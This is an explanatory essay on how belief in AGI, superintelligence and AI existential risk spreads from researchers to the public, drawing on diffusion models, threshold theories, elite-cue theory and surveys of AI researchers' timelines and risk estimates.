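# How belief in transformative AI and the Singularity spreads from experts to the public, and how fast

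## What acceptance means, and who has to accept what

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Several other terms overlap with it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or beats skilled people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. The Singularity is a predicted point at which machine-driven progress becomes so fast that human affairs cannot continue as before. Some people who expect these things also warn of existential risk, the risk that humanity will go extinct or suffer a severe and permanent loss of control over its future.

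In the 1960s a few scientists were making such predictions to almost no audience. By 2023 the UN Secretary-General was telling governments to take the warnings seriously. It is an empirical question how a claim spreads that far, whether expert backing helps, and how many years each step takes. These questions are separate from whether the claim is true, because a public that is slow to accept it may be behind or may be right to wait.

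### Four claims under one name

People who talk of "believing in" AGI or the Singularity often treat four claims as one: that human-level AI is possible, that it is near, that it would transform society, and that it could end humanity. A person can accept almost any combination of these claims.

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, held the first without the second. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, yet he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He also took the usual argument for superintelligence apart, so that a doubter could see which step to deny:

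1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, before long.
2. If there is, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human will follow soon after.
3. If that happens, AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse will follow soon after.

"Before long" here means within centuries and "soon after" within decades, and each step is conditional on no disaster or deliberate decision stopping it. Suppose someone gives the first step a 70% chance, and each later step a 70% chance if the one before it holds. Although she thinks each step is likely, the chance that all three hold is about 34%, so she should doubt that this route leads to superintelligence. A pollster would count her as a believer if the question was about the first step, but probably as a sceptic if it was about the conclusion.

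Someone who flatly denies that machines can be intelligent may still concede a lot about what they can do. The philosopher John Searle argued that a machine could reproduce human behaviour and still understand nothing. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, so a follower of Searle could agree that machines will surpass people in that sense.

Experts' views on when general intelligence will arrive are just as easy to misread. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, surveyed 475 AI researchers for a March 2025 report. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, 76% of them thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. A researcher could give that answer and still expect general intelligence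 soon by another method.

Believing in AGI also doesn't settle what AGI would do to society. The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe economic research on bottlenecks, in which slow innovation in one sector holds back every sector that depends on it. Someone persuaded by this research could expect very capable machines but only moderate growth. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects total transformation and welcomes it as a merger of human and machine intelligence. Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts public talk about AI into hype, doom, denial and normalcy, based on what she calls valence, effectiveness and trajectory. Hype and doom can involve the same view of how powerful AI will become and differ only on whether that is good.

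A person can accept the fourth claim without accepting the other three. Someone who agrees that AI could destroy humanity may be picturing a faulty computer in charge of nuclear missiles, not AGI. Definitions of AGI also vary. Fisher and Severini use the term for AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a range of tasks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, uses it for systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The second standard is much higher, so the same person could reasonably expect AI to meet the two standards decades apart.

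### Five levels of acceptance

People also accept a claim to different degrees. Suppose a pollster calls Ruth, a 52-year-old pharmacist, and asks her about the claim that AI may destroy humanity.

| Level | A question that tests it | Ruth's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Having heard the claim | Have you come across the idea that AI might destroy humanity? | Yes, on television |
| Thinking it possible | Do you agree that it might? | Yes |
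| Expecting it soon | When, if ever? | She has never thought about it |
| Ranking it as a priority | What are the country's most important problems? | Prices, hospitals, immigration |
| Acting on it | Has it changed your vote, your work or your savings? | No |

Ruth's answers are consistent. The second question presents the idea, and she finds it plausible. In the fourth, she has to name the topics herself, and AI does not come to mind. Pollsters call how readily a topic comes to mind its salience. A newspaper could truthfully count Ruth among the people who think AI may end the human race, even though a politician could correctly conclude that she will never cast a vote over it.

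People do not have to reach the levels in order. Chalmers argued that even a small chance of a Singularity would justify serious thought about it, so a person can move from "possible" to something like "priority" without believing that the event is near. In the survey of 111 experts, 78% thought that people who do technical work on AI should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Experts can agree on that without committing to a date or a probability. People can also act on a claim they only half believe. The computer scientist and novelist Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that automation confers such an advantage that a ban only ensures someone else gets it. An executive who is unsure about superintelligence, but sure that rivals are pursuing it, therefore has a reason to pursue it too.

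The lag between two groups, which measures how fast belief spreads, is the time between majority acceptance in one and majority acceptance in the other. The comparison is valid only if both groups accept the same claim at the same level. Comparing the year when most researchers expected AGI within decades with the year when most voters thought it possible does not measure a lag, because expecting AGI within decades is a stronger belief than thinking it possible.

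### The supposed chain

The usual account of how belief spreads involves AI researchers, other academics, students and the general public. In one version, belief passes from each group to the next in that order. Researchers see the evidence first and persuade their colleagues in other fields, students learn from both, and the public hears from all of them through the press. If so, expert endorsement causes much of the spread, and each group should follow the one before it after some delay.

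In the rival picture, each group reacts directly to what AI systems visibly do and to novels and films about robots, instead of taking its view from the previous group in a chain. Opinion in all four groups might then change at the same time when a striking product appears, or the public might change its mind first. Whether experts endorsed the claim or stayed silent would make little difference.

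Both pictures could be right, each for a different level of acceptance. A film may be enough to make people think a catastrophe is possible, but they may need something closer to a trusted authority before they treat it as a priority. The early history of the Singularity idea is a first, rough test.

### The idea's standing from 1965 to 2014

The statistician I. J. Good set out the core argument in a 1965 article. An "ultraintelligent machine" would surpass any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design better machines, which could design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion." Good thought such a machine more likely than not within the twentieth century. He also thought people needed it: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine" (quoted on organism.earth's *All quotes from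 Irving John Good’s* page). Good was an eminent academic, but according to Chalmers few people appreciated the article at the time, which suggests that an expert's standing alone is not enough to spread a claim.

Vinge named the Singularity in a 1983 opinion piece and gave the idea its best-known statement in 1993, at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and named human extinction as one possible result. He also asked, "How will the approach of the Singularity spread across the human world view?" His answer was close to the second picture. He expected critics of machine intelligence to get good press for as long as hardware fell short of the brain. Then signs would accumulate, above all the automation of higher and higher-level jobs, until the idea became commonplace.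 He believed that new ideas once took decades to reach the wider culture but now took about eighteen months, though he allowed that this might only be his own imagination failing with age.

Vinge's own idea took longer to gain acceptance. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on it from scholars, futurists and science-fiction writers, many of whom accepted some of Vinge's claims and rejected others. Hanson himself expected new kinds of minds within a century, including human minds copied into computers and sped up. He rejected runaway self-improvement, arguing that designers make the easy improvements first, so each further gain is harder. The philosopher Max More was sure that human-level AI would arrive eventually, but he expected money, organisations and the slowness of physical work to hold it back, and predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". A big enough surge would still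 be transformative AI. More also noticed that his doubts were unusual, since most people who heard Vinge's case doubted human-level AI but had little trouble with the step from there to superintelligence.

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* brought the idea to a mass readership in 2005. He argued that any one technology follows an S-curve, improving quickly and then levelling off, but that successive technologies together produce exponential growth. He extended this trend to a Singularity in the mid-2040s. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who was sympathetic to Kurzweil's outlook, wrote in 2007 that the vast majority of AI researchers in academia and industry remained deeply sceptical of it.

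AAAI's president then convened a panel of leading researchers, and AAAI cited both Good and Vinge in its charge to the panel. The chairs, Horvitz and Selman, reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control. Some panellists saw expectation and concern growing among the public, and pointed to Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film of it. The panel's subgroup on long-term concerns suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were.

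This fits poorly with a simple chain from experts to the public, because the public was stirring while the experts were trying to calm it. But the evidence is thin, since the panellists had not measured public feeling and were only giving their impression of it. They may have noticed only that people had heard the claim. Also, Vinge was a computer scientist and Kurzweil a decorated inventor, so readers they persuaded had, in a sense, taken the word of an expert, though not a typical one.

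Academics paid attention next, though many philosophers wrote to object. Chalmers wrote his 2010 paper partly because he thought the academic resistance "a shame", and Chalmers (2012), in *The singularity*, replied to 26 contributions in a journal symposium. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that such a machine would be very hard to control. It became a bestseller and was endorsed by Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. By then, almost fifty years after Good's article, the idea had reached science-fiction writers, general readers, some philosophers and several technology billionaires, in roughly that order. AI researchers as a profession had not obviously taken it up before any of them.

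### Who counts as an expert

Bostrom set aside Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments about timing and relied on surveys of experts, concluding from them that human-level machine intelligence was likely by mid-century. Fisher and Severini doubt that this approach was as neutral as it looks. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters themselves had run, and only 31% of those invited to the more recent survey replied. People who attend a meeting on AGI, or who choose to answer questions about its date, probably take AGI seriously already. The pollsters acknowledged this problem.

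The complaint about sampling is part of a larger argument between what Fisher and Severini call "transformationalists", who think continued AI development will profoundly change society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Each camp has a strong and a weak form. Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, think the change is inevitable, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, think it is probable. Weak skeptics make their own long-range forecasts and reach a different conclusion. The forecaster Theodore Modis, for example, thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think such long-range forecasts are not worth making.

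In Fisher and Severini's view, the camps disagree more about history than about computers, specifically about whether innovations come faster than the bottlenecks that block them. If they do, the result is a Singularity; if the two keep pace, growth stays steady; if bottlenecks come faster, progress stagnates. Knowing how a neural network works does not tell anyone which of these worlds we live in. The historian Henry Adams is a good example. In the 1900s, with no computer to study, he extrapolated from the growth of coal output and concluded that technological progress would approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini want philosophers of history and science, epistemologists and political theorists to count among the experts, and they criticise the Secretary-General for treating a 2023 statement on extinction risk as the uniform view of the field.

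The argument is persuasive about Kurzweil, whose law of progress starts at the Big Bang, but weaker against more modest believers. Fisher and Severini hold that anyone who expects AGI soon must assume continuing exponential progress. Chalmers distrusted hardware trends and thought software was the main obstacle, yet he still thought human-level AI was more likely than not this century. He allowed more time than people who expect AGI soon, but his reasoning shows that the belief does not have to depend on exponential progress. Some of the dispute can also be settled by waiting. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%; use in the United States later passed 90%. The people who build AI systems are also usually the first to know what those systems can do at a given time, though not necessarily how they will affect society.

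Whose opinion counts as expert depends on the claim. AI researchers are best qualified to judge whether human-level AI is possible, and they have some advantage in judging whether it is near. Economists and historians are at least as qualified to judge whether it would transform society. No established discipline covers the risk of extinction, and choosing experts by their knowledge of the arguments about it could bias the result. In the survey of 111 experts, many did not know specific concepts from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, and the least concerned knew the fewest. Learning the concepts may make people worry, or it may be that only worried people bother to learn them. In the second case, a panel chosen for its knowledge of the subject would be made up of people who were already convinced.

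## Theories of how a belief spreads from experts to everyone else

Ruth the pharmacist probably won't hear an expert's views on AI directly from the expert. She may see a clip on television, hear about them from a customer, or learn of them at dinner from her brother, who has read something. Social scientists have argued since the 1940s about which of these routes matters most. Their theories differ on how fast a belief should spread and on what an expert's endorsement adds. They developed these theories by studying elections, household appliances, riots and revolutions, not AI, and some of their assumptions fail for beliefs about the future.

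### Opinion leaders

During the 1940 presidential campaign, researchers studied how American voters made up their minds. They were surprised to find that other people influenced the voters more than newspapers and radio did. The sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld followed this up in *Personal Influence* (1955), which examined who influenced more than 700 women in Decatur, Illinois, on shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. They hypothesized a "two-step flow", in which ideas often pass from the media to opinion leaders, and from them to people who pay less attention.

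An opinion leader in this sense is the neighbour or colleague whom others happen to ask, not an expert or a celebrity. In *His Master's Voice*, Katz (2022) recalled the suspicion that such people simply followed politics in the media more closely than those they influenced. His earlier review, *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957), found the two-step hypothesis largely confirmed but too simple. Opinion leaders read and listen more, but most take their views mainly from other people, so there may be three or four steps.

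If Katz and Lazarsfeld were right, an expert's warning about AI persuades few people directly, and its effect depends on whether it reaches the people whom others ask about technology. People who follow the news closely should then accept the claim first and everyone else later, though the theory doesn't predict how much later. The claim might also stop spreading once it reaches these opinion leaders. Voters talk about candidates before an election because they have to choose one, but nobody has to choose a view on superintelligence, so an opinion leader may accept the idea and never have occasion to pass it on.

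### Rogers's adopter groups

By the third edition of *Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 1983), the communication scholar Everett Rogers had collected more than 3,000 publications on how new things catch on. He defined an innovation as any idea, practice or object that seems new to the person considering it, so a belief can count as one. He called the first 2.5% of people to adopt an innovation innovators, the next 13.5% early adopters, the next 34% the early majority, the next 34% the late majority and the last 16% laggards. The cumulative number of adopters follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off.

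Rogers got the percentages by cutting a bell curve at fixed distances from the average date of adoption, so they are the same for every innovation and no observation could refute them. They also cover only people who eventually adopt. Rogers criticized his own field for "pro-innovation bias", the assumption that an innovation ought to spread to everyone. Someone who applied his labels carelessly to transformative AI would class every doubter as a late believer.

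Everett Rogers opened *Diffusion of Innovations* with a campaign that failed. Peru's public health service, known throughout Latin America for its efficiency, tried to persuade the villagers of Los Molinos to boil their drinking water. The experts were right and united, but after two years of home visits, their health worker had persuaded only eleven of about 200 families. Local custom linked boiled water with illness, and talk of germs nobody could see did little to change the villagers' minds.

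Rogers also thought that people adopt an innovation sooner when they can see its results. According to *Understanding Diffusion of Innovations*, a summary of his ideas, visible results reduce uncertainty and get friends and neighbours talking. Because people can try a chatbot now but can't see a transformed economy before it arrives, the belief that AI is capable should spread sooner than the belief that it will remake society, even if the same experts endorse both.

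### The Bass model

The marketing scholar Frank Bass turned this kind of description into an equation in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). He assumed that people adopt for two reasons. Some respond to influences from outside the group, such as advertising and news, however many others have already adopted. Others imitate earlier adopters. If p is the strength of outside influence and q the strength of influence from other adopters, the share of the population that has adopted after t years is

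F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

The formula follows from the assumption that people who have not yet adopted do so at a yearly rate of p + qF, where F is the share of the population that already has. *Forecasting the Diffusion of an Innovation Prior to Launch* (Albers, 2004) gives average values of p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. With these values, the rate is 3% a year at launch. Once half the population has adopted, the rest adopt at a rate of 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5, or 22% a year.

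To find when half have adopted, set F(t) to one half and solve for t, which gives t = ln(2 + q/p) / (p + q). With the average values this is 2.686 / 0.41, or about 6.6 years. New adoptions peak slightly earlier, at about 6.2 years. Other values give quite different timetables:

| Outside influence p | Influence from adopters q | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.38 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 11.8 |
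| 0.06 (doubled) | 0.38 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| 0.03 | 0.76 (doubled) | 1.7 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| 0.003 (a tenth) | 0.38 | 7.1 | 12.7 | 18.4 |
| 0.03 | 0 (no imitation) | 3.5 | 23.1 | 76.8 |

When the population is the general public, expert endorsement belongs mostly in p. In *The Bass Model of Diffusion*, Jeyaraj and Sabherwal (2014) explain that p covers all influence from outside the group, including the mass media and members of other populations. Doubling p speeds up early adoption more than doubling q does, but doubling q does more to win over the last doubters. A single burst of publicity achieves much less than a lasting increase in p. Suppose a famous warning doubles p from 0.03 to 0.06 for the first year only. At the end of that year, 7% of the public has adopted the belief instead of 3.6%, and adoption reaches 50% about nine months sooner. The same burst in the sixth year would bring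 the halfway point forward by only two months, because by then most of the influence comes from other adopters.

These numbers illustrate how the model works and are not a forecast. *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) calculated the averages from 213 applications in 15 articles. They describe consumer goods and similar products, and nobody has measured p or q for belief in transformative AI. Van den Bulte and Lilien examined twelve innovations in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* and found that even product estimates shifted systematically as they added later observations. When the observed total of adopters rose by 10%, the estimate of p rose by about 15% and that of q fell by about 10%. Albers adds that the estimated final number of adopters becomes stable only once the data include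 the sales peak, which is too late to predict the peak.

I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion is a harder test for the model. If it had spread from then on like an average product, 90% of people would have accepted it by about 1977, but hardly anyone had heard of it by then. Even with p at a tenth of the average, half the population would have accepted it by about 1978.

A more likely explanation is that the argument became more convincing as machines improved. Bass's original equation leaves this out because it treats the innovation's perceived value as constant. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such models, describes a 1994 extension by Bass and colleagues that multiplies the whole adoption rate by a factor that depends on things like price. An analyst could replace price with some measure of AI progress, so that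 a striking new system would raise everyone's rate of adopting the belief at the same time. Experts would then matter less than the products, as in the view that each group reacts directly to what it sees AI do.

### When people stop believing

Jeyaraj and Sabherwal list among Bass's assumptions that adopters never give up the innovation. This is probably his least realistic assumption when applied to beliefs. A refrigerator sale remains a sale, but someone who accepts in March that AGI is five years away might change their mind after reading a good rebuttal in May, or simply forget about it.

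Dropping it changes the forecast a great deal. Langrené and colleagues describe a version by Guarnera and Sebastiani (2019) in which adopters quit at a rate μ. Without its random term, acceptance stops growing when new believers exactly replace those who lapse:

(1 − F)(p + qF) = μF

With the average p and q, acceptance levels off at about 76% if believers lapse at a rate of 10% a year, and at about 35% if the rate is 30%. If the rate is above 22%, a majority never accepts the claim, even if experts keep repeating it. An observer could not tell from three years of rising acceptance alone where it would level off.

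People who predict AGI by a certain year risk losing their believers if that year passes without it. A vaguer claim, such as that AI will eventually transform society, can't be proven wrong by a missed date, so it should keep its believers longer.

### Granovetter's thresholds

Bass used one p and one q for the whole population. The sociologist Mark Granovetter thought the differences between people mattered. His *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will.

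His main example is a crowd of 100 people in a square where a riot may start. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone. The others have thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 99. When the first person breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would be willing to be the second rioter, and the riot would end with one participant. The average threshold is 49.50 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second, but a newspaper would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

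Academics deciding whether to say in public that superintelligence is possible could be in the same position. Two fields could have nearly the same average opinion, yet everyone might say it in one field and only one person in the other. Granovetter also modeled 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As he widened the spread while keeping the average fixed, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. A pollster tracking average opinion would have had no warning of the jump.

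Chance also affects whether a belief spreads. Suppose people gather in random groups of 100 from a large population with thresholds spread evenly from 0% to 99%. In 37% of the groups, nobody is willing to go first. In another 14%, one person starts and nobody follows. So the idea fails to spread in about half of the groups, although it could spread through other groups drawn from the same population. When one university or country takes up a belief and a similar one does not, the difference may therefore be due to chance.

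Friendship can also change the outcome. Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 in which 48 people have joined a riot, and a person whose threshold for joining is 50%. If he counts friends double, and 15 of his 20 friends in the crowd are rioting, he sees the share of rioters as 52.5% and joins. Ties within a laboratory or a student society could have the same effect on opinions about AI.

This theory gives no timetable and is hard to use for prediction, because people's thresholds become visible mainly when they act. David Dozier tested it with records of when each woman in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning between 1964 and 1973. He estimated how thresholds depended on women's characteristics in 18 villages, then predicted the outcome in the other five. His predictions were more accurate than those of standard methods when the characteristics explained more than half of the variation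 in thresholds, and less accurate when they explained less. But he could not have measured some of those characteristics beforehand. Nobody has even a rough distribution of thresholds for belief in transformative AI.

Thresholds can also describe behaviour that doesn't reflect belief. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys who joined in crimes they thought were wrong because they would have lost status by refusing. An academic might likewise start mentioning AGI in grant applications once enough colleagues do, while privately thinking it is nonsense.

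### Committed minorities

Some things, such as news, can pass from one person to another in a single contact. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, argued that people want to see several others engage in risky or controversial behaviour before they do it themselves, and called this complex contagion. A chance acquaintance in another city is very useful for spreading news but rarely enough for complex contagion, which needs groups of people who all know one another.

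People can learn from a single contact that some scientists fear AI, but they may not believe those scientists until several friends or colleagues do. If so, awareness should spread quickly across the whole population while belief grows within close-knit groups.

In a later experiment, *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), the sociologist Damon Centola, Becker and colleagues tested how large a minority must be to win over a whole group. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added a committed minority of confederates who always used the same alternative name.

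In the five groups where the minority was smaller than 25%, only 6% of the ordinary participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where the minority was 25% or more, most of the ordinary participants adopted it. In one pair of groups, the only difference between failure and success was one extra confederate.

Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure. Before their experiment, estimates of the critical size ran from 10% to 40%, and *Vanishing size of critical mass for tipping points in social convention* (2021) argues that much smaller groups may be enough. The experiment also doesn't show that belief in AGI will spread through a profession once a quarter of its members are convinced, because participants had no reason to prefer one name to another except that matching paid. A computer scientist deciding whether AI will surpass humans presumably cares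 whether it is true, and gains little by agreeing with the next person she meets.

The experiment is a better guide to pure conventions, such as whether "AGI" is a respectable term at a conference. A determined minority might well change such a convention. That change would affect belief indirectly, by making it easier for people who already half agree to say so.

### Opinions that people keep to themselves

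These theories depend on people noticing who has already adopted a belief. A neighbour's opinion of superintelligence, unlike her new car, is invisible unless she mentions it. Many people can therefore privately hold a view while each wrongly thinks that few others do, which is called pluralistic ignorance. Granovetter's chain reaction can then stall even when people's thresholds would allow it to continue, because those who would adopt the belief after 20 others don't know that 20 others already have.

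The economist Timur Kuran used such silence to explain revolutions. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) distinguishes a person's private preference, which she would express in a secret ballot, from the preference she states publicly. When she speaks publicly, she weighs the rewards and punishments she expects from others against the discomfort of misrepresenting herself. Kuran calls this misrepresentation preference falsification. Those who hate the regime most speak out first. As open opposition grows, speaking out becomes safer, so the next most hostile join them, and a government that looked secure can collapse within months.

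The process takes nearly everyone by surprise. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled, a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Afterwards the revolution looked inevitable, because people who had kept their grievances secret now talked about them freely. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) gives a similar account of the East European revolutions of 1989.

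This could apply to AI researchers. A young scientist who privately expected superintelligence might have kept quiet while her seniors were calling it science fiction. Once someone eminent said he expected it, she and others like her could say so too. An outsider would think he had persuaded them, when he had only made it less risky to say what they already believed. Kuran's model takes private preferences as fixed, so it describes a sudden change in what people say with no change in what they think.

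But researchers could also hide doubt. At a company raising money to build AGI, expressing doubt may be riskier than expressing belief. The usual check is to compare anonymous answers with public statements. If Kuran's account is right, anonymous surveys should have shown considerable belief before anyone spoke up, and the answers should have changed little after the famous statement. If anonymous answers shifted along with public statements, people really did change their minds. The check is imperfect because researchers may not trust a survey's promise of anonymity.

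### United and divided elites

The political scientist John Zaller gave prominent people a much larger role. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), he argued that most citizens form opinions from the messages of elites, by which he meant politicians, officials, journalists, activists and experts. An elite cue is a signal from an elite that people use instead of studying a question themselves.

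Zaller's model has three steps. People receive messages, and those who follow politics closely receive more of them. They then accept or reject each message, resisting those that clash with their values only if they know enough to notice the clash. When a pollster calls, they answer from whatever considerations are on their minds. If the last step is right, Ruth may have agreed that AI might destroy humanity because she had no stored opinion and the question reminded her of something she had seen on television.

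The model predicts that when elites of all parties agree, opinion moves in the same direction across the public, and furthest among the best informed, because nobody receives a cue to resist. If elites split by party, each side's supporters follow their own leaders, and the best informed end up furthest apart. In Zaller's best-known case, the Vietnam War, most leaders of both American parties backed the war in 1964, and well-informed liberals and conservatives were both more likely to support it than badly informed ones were. By 1970 the leaders had divided over the war, and the well-informed public had divided too.

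Timing then depends on the elites. Public opinion should shift about as fast as the messages in the news do, and it should shift back if the messages change or stop. Opinion in Zaller's model can therefore change much faster than buying does in the Bass model, but the change doesn't sustain itself. Psychologists use a narrower version of this idea, the gateway belief model, to study what happens when people learn that most experts agree.

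The theory's predictions are less clear for AI than for war. AI researchers disagree, but Ruth cannot easily tell which of them are on her side. If experts disagree and neither party takes a position, she hears conflicting messages without the party labels she would normally use to choose between them, and her answers may depend mostly on what she heard last. If the parties take opposing positions, worry about AI should divide along party lines, most of all among people who follow the news closely. If both parties had endorsed the warnings early on, worry should have risen among supporters of both at the same time.

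### Evidence that would separate the theories

The theories are compatible. A warning might reach opinion leaders through the news, spread among their friends by complex contagion, and stall in a town where nobody admits to being convinced. But the theories predict different results in surveys and experiments.

| Observation | Account it supports |
|---|---|
| Close followers of the news accept a claim first, and their friends accept it later | Two-step flow |
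| Acceptance keeps growing after publicity stops | Bass, since adopters persuade others |
| Acceptance falls back after publicity stops | Zaller, or a Bass model in which believers lapse |
| Almost everyone has heard of the claim, but believers are concentrated in a few circles | Complex contagion |
| Average opinion hardly changes, then most of a group comes round at once | Thresholds or a committed minority |
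| Public statements change suddenly while anonymous answers do not | Kuran |
| Well-informed supporters of different parties move apart | Zaller, with divided elites |
| Researchers, students and the public all move in the month a new product appears | Direct reaction to AI itself |

The table leaves out the S-curve because it would be weak evidence that the belief spread from person to person. Suppose people never influence each other, and each has a private standard for how capable AI must be before she takes the claim seriously. If most standards lie near the middle and AI improves steadily, a few people will accept the claim early, most will accept it around the same time, and a few will hold out, which produces an S-curve without any diffusion. Granovetter discusses the sociologist Max Weber's example of people on a street who all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain. An observer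 who couldn't feel the rain might conclude that they were copying one another.

Timing alone rarely shows whether experts changed public opinion, because experts tend to speak out just when AI has done something impressive. If concern rises after a famous scientist's warning, the scientist may have caused the rise, or he and the public may both have been reacting to the same chatbot. Researchers can test the warning's effect by showing it to only some people, chosen at random. But they usually measure opinions minutes later, and the theories disagree most about how opinions change over the following years.

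## Surveys of AI researchers: how their own expectations have moved

Since 2016, several teams have asked AI researchers when they expect machines to match people and how dangerous that would be. Most respondents think such machines will probably exist this century, but they disagree by decades about the date and even more about the danger. Their expected dates hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved sharply in 2023.

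### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the longest series of these surveys. In 2016 she and her colleagues surveyed researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. They asked almost identical questions in the summer of 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of the October 2023 survey, which expanded the pool to authors from six conferences and journals.

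The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents named a year for each of several probabilities, while others gave a probability for each of several years. Grace's team combined the answers into one forecast.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where respondents had published | NeurIPS, ICML | NeurIPS, ICML | Six venues |
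| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | About 17% | 15% |
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median probability of extinction or something similarly bad, by question | 5% | 5%, 5%, 10% | 5%, 5%, 10%, 5% |

If AI had improved as researchers expected, their forecast year would have stayed about the same, however impressive the improvement. So progress up to 2022 seems to have gone roughly as they expected, and something in the next 15 months surprised them.

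The team also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 2023 forecast was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. The two dates should be close, since an occupation is a collection of tasks, so neither is much use as a prediction. The changes between surveys are more informative because the wording stayed the same. Both dates came forward, the one for occupations by 48 years, though the wider sample in 2023 may account for some of that.

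The polls from 2012 and 2013 that Bostrom relied on had already given a median of 2040 to 2050. But they asked about machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical person, an easier standard than the one in later surveys, so a similar date in those surveys doesn't necessarily mean that the profession took ten years to catch up with the enthusiasts who came to those early meetings.

In 2023, Grace's team also asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Among the 1,321 who answered, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave large numbers. If 75 people out of 100 answer 5% and the other 25 answer 50%, for example, the median is 5% and the mean is about 16%. A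 headline saying that researchers see a 5% chance of extinction therefore gives only the median answer, and researchers don't agree on that figure.

Other respondents, chosen at random, saw narrower versions of the question. One version covered only extinction or disempowerment caused by people losing control of AI. Its median was 10%, higher than the median for the broader question, even though the narrower outcome can't be more likely, so the answers depend somewhat on the wording. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so a small change of opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%, while a larger one can leave it unchanged.

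Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024, but in October 2025 she was still describing its results as "coming soon". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers who answered favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This doesn't show whether the dates researchers expect have moved again, because someone could hold that view out of concern about unemployment or fraud without expecting superintelligence.

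### The dispute over what the surveys measure

The surveys have had a large audience. According to Grace, the first was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. When journalists repeat a figure from the surveys, it becomes a consensus message, a statement of what experts think. Several AI researchers have objected that this message is misleading.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes complaints about the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part. In some of them, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, and he thought almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of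 the AI company Hugging Face said the survey's six venues did not include the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that senior people with full inboxes would ignore the invitation, as she had. Other critics noted that AI Impacts had received money from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a threat to human survival.

These complaints amount to two separate charges: that the wrong people answered, and that the questions themselves produced the concern.

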